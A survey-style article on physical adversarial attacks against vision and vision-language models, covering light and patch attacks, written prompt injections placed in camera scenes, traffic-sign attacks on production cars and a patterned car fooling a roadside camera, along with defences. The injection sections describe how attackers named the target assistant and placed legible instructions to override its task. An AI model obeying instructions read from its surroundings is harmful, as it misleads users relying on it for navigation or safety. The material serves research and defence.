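The physical tests used 5-to-7-second clips of real objects, filmed with a phone on a tripod, and measured the share of frames in which the attack succeeded. That share was higher for EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP than for OpenAI's CLIP. In the simulation, OpenAI's CLIP had been the easiest to fool and EVA-CLIP the hardest, so the order was nearly reversed. The simulated results appear to be a poor guide to which model will fail in front of a camera, although with only a few short clips, the choice of objects could also explain the difference. The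 camera didn't move, so the tests don't show whether a triangle would still work from another angle.

The researchers tested generative models on images with the triangles they had computed against CLIP-type image networks. LLaVA-1.6 answered 64% of questions correctly on clean images and 26% on attacked ones, as judged by GPT-4. For OpenFlamingo, a smaller model, accuracy fell from 45% to 3%. Both models contain image networks of the kinds the triangles were made to fool, so the attack transfers to them more easily than it would to a wholly unknown system.

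With real light, one model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. These examples show that the light can change the object a model names in free text, but the researchers selected them from the videos and gave no success rate. They call their method the first physical attack on vision-language models. That claim is hard to accept because the apple with the "iPod" label came five years earlier.

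### Written instructions in front of the camera

Unlike a written label, which gives the model a wrong name, a physical prompt injection gives it an instruction, such as to ignore its task and output a particular word. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small ground vehicle that sent its camera images to a model for navigation decisions.

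The attacker doesn't know the user's question but knows the system's name, in this case Nova. In a small trial, all four models ignored an instruction addressed to "Bob" and obeyed the same one addressed to "Nova". The researchers therefore had a language model write 100 instructions containing the name. They pasted each onto pictures of an object such as a paper bag, at random sizes and angles, and kept the one that a separate open model could transcribe most reliably. They averaged CLIP's attention over several frames and put the instruction on the accessible spot that received the most.

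Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target word appeared in the model's output. A success shows that the model could read the writing and let it determine the answer, but not necessarily that the model misidentified an object. A misleading label would at least have to be legible to the model.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini Pro 002 | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
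| 1 metre | 93% | 99% | 96% | 81% |
| 3 metres | 82% | 89% | 85% | 50% |
| 5 metres | 36% | 28% | 31% | 5% |
| Straight on | 93% | 98% | 99% | 67% |
| 45° to the side | 69% | 70% | 71% | 53% |
| 60° to the side | 12% | 31% | 9% | 3% |
| Daytime | 98% | 100% | 98% | 61% |
| Night | 95% | 97% | 91% | 55% |
| Paper bag | 98% | 98% | 98% | 60% |
| Book | 85% | 60% | 98% | 50% |
| Screen | 98% | 98% | 98% | 5% |
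| Poster | 86% | 43% | 98% | 40% |

Distance and angle matter most. At 5 metres the writing fills a twenty-fifth of the image area it fills at 1 metre, and success falls to about a third or less. At 60 degrees, success was only 3% to 31% across the six models tested, although the paper describes the attack as highly robust to changes of viewpoint. Lighting made little difference, even at night. The effect of the object carrying the writing varied by model. The screen worked almost every time except on Llama, while the bag worked on Claude more than twice as often as the poster.

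In a simulated city, tilting the text by 45 degrees cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 92% to 43%, although volunteers still rated the text perfectly legible. An attacker therefore has to keep the writing upright and fairly large, which also makes it easier for passers-by to notice.

### Smart glasses and filters for text

In *Devil in the Lens* (July 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses and gave them to 12 models. Two of their six tasks concern what the model reports about the scene. In one, a printed instruction near some stairs tells the model to describe the way ahead as flat. In the other, the text tells it to give the wrong direction for an exit.

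A second model, GPT-5.2, judged the answers. For exits, it counted an attack as successful only if the tested model gave the wrong direction as its own answer, without attributing it to the writing. This test is stricter than looking for a target word. That may partly explain why GPT-4o failed on only 26% of photographs taken from 1 metre, averaged over all six tasks, compared with 93% in Ling's navigation test. The attacks' success rate again fell with distance, from 67% at 1 metre to 29% at 2.5 metres for Qwen3-VL-235B, the most vulnerable model.

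The researchers then tried filtering the image before it reached the model. Text-recognition software finds the writing in the picture, and a language model scores each piece of text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. The filter blurs any text that scores above 0.7, so ordinary signs should stay legible. The table shows the attack's success rate without and with the filter. A dash means that no attack succeeded without the filter.

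| Model | Stairs, no filter | Stairs, filter | Exit, no filter | Exit, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 15.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.4% | 7.6% | 23.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | 53.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 11.5% | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.5% | 23.0% | 0% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.0% | 3.8% | 0% | – |

The filter prevented most of the errors, but nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/26, so each probably comes from only 26 photographs. The text about stairs caused no errors in Gemini 3 Flash, but the model did worse than its predecessor on exits, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer.

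This filter probably wouldn't stop a plain written label, such as the word "iPod" on an apple, because the label isn't an instruction. An attacker who knew about the filter might also word an instruction to score below the threshold. QuISE, the defence that Lu, Yin and Huang propose, asks the model which pieces of writing could affect its answer, whether or not they look malicious. It then makes two copies of the image with that writing replaced by different, irrelevant words. If the model gives the same answer to both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer to the original image.

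On the photographs with real handwritten notes, QuISE raised accuracy from 78.7% to 95.6% for InternVL3.5-8B, from 89.7% to 98.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 99.1% to 99.7% for GPT-4.1-mini. Across all the attacks in the study, the method corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by the text and made about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong.

With this method, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its usual score on clean images when the questions required reading, such as what a sign says. The method also has to query the model several times for each image, which makes it harder to use on a live feed.

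### Computed patches and small models

Researchers have also computed patches to attack vision-language models directly. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, published in October, compared six object detectors with five vision-language models small enough to run on cameras, vehicles and other edge devices. Each model had to draw a box around a person wearing a patch. Despite the word "Physical" in the title, they added all the patches digitally and did not print or film any. They also did not test whether a patch changes the name a model gives an object.

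The attack was white-box, with a separate patch for each model. For a vision-language model, the patch minimises

log P(token that opens the person's box | image, question)

During training they varied the patch's angle by up to 20 degrees and its brightness by up to 10%, a narrower range than Athalye's team used for the turtle. A patch on someone's chest hides part of the person, so as a control they counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size.

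| Vision-language model | Patch caused a failure |
|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% |

The detectors ranged from 18.2% to 78.3%, so replacing a detector with a small vision-language model doesn't reliably make a system safer. The differences within the table are harder to interpret. PaliGemma and InternVL begin their answer with a special token that determines whether it will include a box, and the attack can suppress that token. The other three write the coordinates as ordinary text, so the same attack can only move the box. Their lower rates may reflect a poorly suited attack, and one designed to move the box might work better.

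Liang and colleagues kept each patch fixed and rephrased the question put to the model, which changed failure rates substantially. MiniCPM's rose from 9.2% to as much as 42.7%, while InternVL's fell from 57.7% to as little as 28.0%. Neither an attacker who doesn't know the question nor a manufacturer who has tested only one phrasing can predict the result well.

### Which commercial models have faced these tests

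The commercial models in these camera tests are mostly one or more generations old.

| Company | Misleading written labels | Written instructions in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Google | None | Gemini 1 Pro and Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash |

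The newest models tested in these studies are Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, both smaller, cheaper versions in their families. None of the studies tested the leading models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The tests of coloured light and computed patches used only models with downloadable weights, so they give no success rate for any commercial model.

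## Tests on deployed systems, the conditions that matter, and defences

Researchers usually test an attack on a model they run themselves, in conditions they choose. How well the attack would work elsewhere depends on how much it weakens when those conditions change, and on what a finished product does with the model's output.

Much of the evidence on both points comes from attacks that hide an object from a detector, which is usually easier than producing a chosen wrong label. A patch that hides a banana only has to push the detector's confidence below its reporting threshold, and poor light or a partly blocked view can help, whereas a patch that makes the detector report "toaster" has to raise that label's score above all the others. Results for hiding therefore probably overstate how well a mislabelling attack would work in the same conditions.

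### Changing one condition at a time

Printing a patch can remove most of its effect. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) computed patches for a model car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They pasted each patch into an image, then printed it on a professional printer and photographed it on the object from half a metre. The table gives the detector's average confidence in the real object.

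| Detector | No patch | Patch added digitally | Patch printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The printed patches kept only about a fifth to a quarter of their digital effect. Biton and colleagues partly blame colour errors, noting that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed versions. The size of the changes is better evidence than the number of changed pixels, because 78.26% of pixels also changed between photographs of an untouched scene taken 30 seconds apart. The largest difference averaged 221 brightness steps between the digital and printed patches, and about 75 between the repeated photographs. The researchers used the default settings of an attack library, so an attacker who allowed for the printer's colours, as Athalye's team did with the turtle, might lose less of the effect.

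In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) varied the conditions separately in a fixed indoor scene. In one test they held a printed patch over an object and turned the patch to either side. The table gives one figure for each direction, showing YOLOv5's confidence in the object.

| Object | No patch | Patch facing camera | Turned 30° | Turned 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.67 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.59 and 0.64 |
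| Cup | 0.78 | 0 | 0.14 and 0 | 0.66 and 0.14 |
| Picture of a person | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.46 and 0.38 | 0.61 and 0.60 |
| Tennis racket | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.16 and 0.33 | 0.75 and 0.85 |

At 60 degrees, the patch looks half as wide to the camera and loses most of its effect. They also tested Lee and Kolter's patch, which suppresses the detection of objects it doesn't touch. It tolerated a tilt of about 40 degrees but failed when they rotated it more than 20 degrees, like a wheel. It also had to be close to the target object in the image, and in digital tests it lost its effect on the tennis racket from about 400 pixels away. Enlarging the patch from 12% to 30% of the image's width made a large difference.

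Lighting produced the biggest gap between simulation and reality. With the camera's exposure fixed, the printed patch kept working in dim light but stopped working entirely once bright areas saturated. When the researchers brightened the image digitally instead, the patch worked at every setting. Under a coloured lamp, the printed patch failed at hues from about blue to magenta, probably because some of its inks had little light to reflect. The researchers then trained a small network to find the digital colour changes that best matched the lamp. In one example, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the simulation, so the simulation made the attack look much stronger than it was.

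The blur tests were only digital. The patch made no difference on heavily blurred images and began to suppress detections only when enough fine detail remained. Reducing the number of colours in the image did not weaken the patch.

The effect of distance is less consistent. Yuan and Zhang tested printed patches designed to make a vision transformer give a chosen wrong label. They had access to the model's internals and tested the patches on seven objects, with about 305 photographs of each.

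| Distance from camera | Target label, within 15° of straight on | Target label, 15° to 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre | 62.57% | 30.22% |
| 1 to 3 metres | 60.71% | 48.96% |
| Over 3 metres | 24.70% | 20.24% |

Success fell by more than half beyond 3 metres. The effect of angle is harder to interpret because the photographs in each group show different mixtures of objects and views. *The Outline of Deception* reports a similar pattern for printed traffic signs and a classifier. Success was close to 80% in the white-box test, fell with distance and stayed about the same across angles. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) used 30 patches to hide people from a detector at distances of up to 9 metres. The detector's average precision for people (AP, on the same scale as mAP but for one kind of object) rose from 60% to 85% as the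 camera moved away, and also rose in stronger light.

Biton and colleagues found the opposite with projected patches. The median drop in confidence grew from 0.65% at half a metre to 15.91% at one metre and 76.53% at 1.5 metres. But beyond 1.5 metres the detector missed their 33-centimetre model car even without a patch, so at 1.5 metres it was probably already close to failing. They also computed a new patch for each combination of conditions, whereas a printed patch can't change as the camera moves.

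In the same 81 runs, the median drop in the detector's confidence was 45.49% straight on but only 10.51% and 6.34% at 20 degrees to either side. Raising the room light from 100 to 400 lux lowered the median drop only from 12.67% to 8.86%. Surface colour mattered more. A patch projected onto a white, light grey or yellow cup reduced the detector's confidence by 100%, compared with 78.44% on a green cup, 46.22% on orange and 44.76% on blue.

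Small samples add to the uncertainty. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes 20 trials of a 24-centimetre printed patch at each combination of distance and angle. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. If a patch succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%.

Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare, because pose, clothing, light and patch position all vary. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) proposes a laboratory test with life-sized cardboard figures, controlled light and patches shown on a screen. Comparing the average detection scores for the patches with those for two controls, a black screen and random noise, would show how much of the effect comes from the pattern and how much from putting anything in front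 of the figure.

### Traffic signs and production cars

An attack on a production car has to work under these physical conditions and against software the attacker does not know. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car in real driving. This black-box attack targeted the classification of speed-limit signs, so it tested mislabelling more directly than most later tests on cars.

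A larger study found that few published attacks work on commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to identify them further.

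The researchers rebuilt three attacks that had transferred between models in earlier physical tests: the stickers from Evtimov and Eykholt's team, and two later attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They computed each pattern on YOLOv5 and again on Faster R-CNN, then drove towards the altered signs at 5 miles per hour on a sunny car-park roof. Each attack was meant to hide the sign, and succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. They ran each combination three times and got the same result each time.

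| Car | Sign | Attacks that worked | Remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successes were the Evtimov team's stickers computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5. FTE failed on every car, although its designers reported success against an unidentified production car. Of all the combinations, 6.67% worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023. That estimate seems too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

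The researchers attribute much of the failure to the cars' memory of signs. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for 1 or 3 seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory every time until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within 3 seconds.

An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work during the whole approach, because the car can store the sign after detecting it for as little as a second. Suppose the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and that the attack works in each stretch with probability x. If the stretches are independent, then

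chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of producing a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With five stretches and x = 0.5, the memory cuts the chance of hiding a sign to about 3% and raises the chance of producing a false one to about 97%.

Wang and colleagues applied a more general version of these formulas to printed signs that they filmed outdoors, attacking detectors whose internals they knew.

| Hiding attack | Average success over distance | Weakest stretch | Estimated success with memory |
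|---|---|---|---|
| Evtimov team's stickers | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

The FTE attack works on about half of all frames but almost never between 15 and 20 metres, so a car that stores the signs it detects would usually detect and store the sign at that distance.

Memory can't explain all the results on real cars. All six attacks failed on car 1, which had no such memory, and the only two successes were on a car that had it. The simplest explanation for car 1 is that the patterns did not transfer to its detector. The same may be true of the other cars, whose software the researchers could not inspect.

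They did not test attacks that change one sign into another. The outcome would depend on whether a later label replaces the one in memory. If the first label stays, the attack has to work when the car first detects the sign from far away. If a later label replaces it, an attack on a speed-limit sign has to work just before the car passes the sign. For a stop sign, the car might show the driver both the wrong sign and the right one.

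### A patterned Toyota and a Flock camera

In August 2026, the cybersecurity researcher Bill Swearingen tested an adversarial pattern on another commercial product, a roadside camera made by Flock Safety. These cameras read number plates and identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and damage. In *An "invisible" car?*, Cluley (2026) describes Swearingen's project, noRecognition, as a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error, and says Swearingen ran 31 million tests over a year.

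Swearingen and the video channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. TechSpot calls this the project's first public test and quotes Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective". According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), the camera recorded the Yaris, but its software did not classify it as a car. The article also notes that this was a single test.

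Donut Media's own tests, which Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) described in September, make the pattern look less effective. The camera's software was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen says the camera saves no photograph below 75% confidence. When only the body was wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had also wrapped the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

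The run without a wrap is a useful control, because these cameras also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. Roseville, California, reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time, according to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*. Carscoops does not mention a second control, a car wrapped just as completely in plain vinyl or random colours, which would show whether the computed pattern mattered or whether covering the windows was enough.

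Neither Carscoops report includes a response from Flock. The pattern was designed to stop the software from recognising a car, and in the successful runs it did. The tests therefore give no evidence that a wrap could make the camera identify the Toyota as something else.

### Voting over frames

A product can also combine several frames before it gives an answer. Suppose a targeted attack produces its label in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent. Over an odd number of frames n, its chance of winning a majority is

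P(majority) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k frames the attack wins. With 11 frames, it needs at least 6.

| Success per frame | Majority of 11 frames | Majority of 101 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 92% | Over 99.99% |

As with the turtle, voting across frames helps whichever side's label appears in most of them. If the system picks the most common label, the attacker doesn't need a majority. The lens sticker for the coffee mug produced "candle" in fewer than half of the frames, but more often than the correct label, so such a system would have chosen "candle".

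Neighbouring frames are not independent, though, because an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. At 30 frames per second, the first and last of 11 frames are a third of a second apart. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves less than 5 metres in that time, so the angle, the light and the size of the pattern hardly change.

A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the outcomes of any two frames have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating the average success rate, n frames are worth only

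n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 11 frames and a correlation of 0.8, that is 11/9, or about 1.2. The vote then does little more than repeat a single frame's answer. An attack with p = 0.3 would win nearly 30% of the time instead of 8%, and one with p = 0.6 would win only slightly more than 60% of the time instead of 75%.

The average can also hide large differences between views, as Yuan and Zhang's measurements show. Suppose an attack succeeds in 60% of frames from half of all viewpoints and in none from the rest, for an average success rate of 0.3. If each vote takes place at one viewpoint, the attack wins 75% of the votes in the first half and none in the second, or about 38% overall, compared with 8% if every frame is assumed to have an independent 0.3 chance of success.

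A system can make its votes more independent by spacing the frames further apart in time. Eleven frames taken half a second apart span 5 seconds, during which the same car travels about 70 metres. The vote then includes very different views of the sign, but the car may pass the sign before the vote is complete.

### Masking with a provable guarantee

A patch can affect the label only if it reaches the model. PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence for classifiers, covers parts of the image in such a way that at least one mask must hide the whole patch, wherever it is. The system only needs to assume a maximum patch size. It then works as follows:

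1. It classifies the image once with each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every other mask to it, one at a time.
3. If all these doubly masked images still give the minority answer, it outputs that label. If no minority answer passes this test, it outputs the majority answer.

The guarantee applies to any image that the model labels correctly under every pair of masks before an attacker adds a patch. When a mask covers the patch, the patched image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the model labels it correctly. If all the first-round labels agree, they must match this label and are therefore correct.

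If the first-round answers disagree, a wrong minority answer can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks is M, which hides the patch and restores the correct answer. A wrong answer therefore can't displace a correct majority. If the correct answer from M is in the minority, it always passes, because it stays correct under every second mask. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence.

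*CertMask* (2025), a successor to PatchCleanser, measures success by certified accuracy, which it defines as the share of test images for which the procedure proves that no patch within the limits can change the prediction. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser achieves 83.9% ordinary accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet, for a single square patch that covers 2% of the image.

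*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (November 2026) reports that the original method certified only 1.7% of traffic-sign images with one network and 4.8% with another, for patches covering 2.4% of the image. The networks often misclassified masked signs even when there was no patch. After mask-aware training, the same defence certified 53.5% and 60.0% of images, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Some signs may be impossible to certify, since a mask can cover the one digit that distinguishes two speed limits.

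Another test used actual adversarial patches, added digitally and designed for the undefended networks. The original PatchCleanser slightly lowered accuracy, from 76.1% to 72.8% on one network and from 76.6% to 74.6% on the other. With the new training, the defended networks reached 80.9% and 85.7%.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. The traffic-sign tests required 666 classifications per image, which matches 36 masks plus their 630 possible pairs. A live system wouldn't need to check every pair, but even the first round of 36 masks would require 1,080 classifications a second at 30 frames per second. A live system also can't easily tell whether the guarantee covers a particular frame, because the proof starts from a clean image and the camera may capture one that already contains a patch. *MRCert* (2026) proposes a way to certify such images after deployment.

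No attack within the limits can succeed on a certified image, so an attacker has to exceed them, most simply with a bigger patch. Brown and colleagues' toaster patch was most reliable when it filled about a fifth of the image or more, ten times the 2% that PatchCleanser covers in the ImageNet test. A round sticker 10 centimetres across fits inside a square covering 2% of the image only when the camera's view is at least about 70 centimetres wide. Larger masks let the defence handle larger patches but hide more of the object. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) studies a related group of defences, which guarantee that the correct label stays among a model's top few, and reports that one method's certified accuracy fell almost linearly as the patch grew.

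An attacker can also use two patches, or a method that affects the whole picture, such as a lens sticker or coloured light. Some certified defences allow for several patches, but Zheng and colleagues found that the computation needed by ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, grows exponentially with the number of patches. Against one single-patch attack, YOLOv3 had an AP of 32.20 without a defence and 69.16 with ObjectSeeker. In the same comparison, NutNet, which looks for patches to remove but offers no guarantee, reached 87.42, about 18 points higher than ObjectSeeker.

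### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training removes a different condition, the model's strong response to the pattern. Developers attack their own model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Each attack takes many extra gradient calculations, so a training step that includes a ten-step attack needs roughly eleven times as many as an ordinary step.

It also works best against patterns like those in the training set. Zheng and colleagues tested Ad-YOLO, a detector that learns to recognise patches as well as objects, by repeatedly computing new patches and training the detector on them. They then retrained it on a much larger collection of patches that excluded two kinds, AdvTshirt and AdvCloak. The table gives its AP for detecting people during attacks.

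| Patch | Original Ad-YOLO | Retrained on more patches |
|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 66.61 | 72.47 |
| AdvTshirt | 8.19 | 37.53 |
| AdvCloak | 18.29 | 22.36 |

The wider training helped with unfamiliar patches too, but Ad-YOLO still missed most people wearing them. An attacker who can invent a new style of pattern therefore has a clear advantage over a developer who has to anticipate it.

The same study also tested each defence against attacks designed with full knowledge of how it worked. Of the defences that detect or outline patches, which include Ad-YOLO, only PAD was largely unaffected. PAD relies on a large segmentation model that is hard to attack with gradients, but it takes about 30 seconds per image. It also did worse than many other defences on printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. NutNet takes about 71 milliseconds, or roughly two frames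 at 30 frames per second, while DIFFender takes about 12 seconds. However, NutNet was easier to attack, because DIFFender's random steps make its gradients less useful to an attacker.

### Tracking over time

Tracking makes a brief success less useful to the attacker. A tracker links the detections of one object across frames, so the system can keep the label "banana" even if a few frames are classified as "toaster". The cars' long memory for traffic signs is an extreme example of this. If the system has already labelled an object correctly, the attacker has to keep causing the wrong classification until the system changes its label.

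Tracking also makes errors last longer, because a tracker that starts with the wrong label may keep it after the adversarial pattern has stopped working. A system that requires more evidence before accepting a label is harder to fool in this way but responds more slowly to real objects.

SIB also has a version that produces false stop signs. On individual frames, it did worse than the version that hides real ones. After allowing for the cars' memory, Wang and colleagues estimated that the false sign would succeed 87.6% of the time against a known detector and 64.2% of the time after transfer to others, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding. They calculated these rates from measured frames and did not show false signs to the cars. Still, the estimates suggest that an attacker who knows about the memory would do better to produce false signs than to hide real ones and try to overcome it.

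### Adding a second sensor

Fooling one camera is not enough if the system has a second sensor. The simplest second sensor is another lens. Biton and colleagues used a two-lens camera and took the higher of the two confidence scores for each object. The table shows YOLOv3's confidence in objects with projected patches.

| Object | One lens | Higher of two lenses |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0 | 0.13 |
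| Potted plant | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Car | 0.16 | 0.59 |

A slightly different viewpoint weakened the attack on all four objects, as the earlier projector tests suggested it would. But using two lenses isn't a reliable defence. In a second attack, on Faster R-CNN, it raised the detector's confidence in the cup from 0 to 0.64 but left its confidence in the car at 0. The lenses record nearly the same pattern, so an attacker could probably optimise it for both.

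LiDAR and radar are harder to fool with ink or light because they measure distance or movement. They can show that a stop sign on a screen is not a separate object, but they are less useful when the camera mislabels a real one. A stop sign and a speed-limit sign are both flat metal plates, so a sensor that measures only distance may have to tell them apart by their outline. A map could show which sign should be there, but it would miss temporary signs.

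Attackers have worked around such checks, as Chahe and colleagues did by placing the false stop sign over a real sign. A system with two sensors also needs a rule for when they disagree, as they probably did when the Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian. If the system acts on a detection from either sensor alone, an attacker can create a false object by fooling just one, but if it requires both to agree, fooling one can hide a real object.

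Sign recognition in many cars may rely on the camera alone. For 12 of the 13 leading US brands that offer it, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the system combines the camera with any other source.
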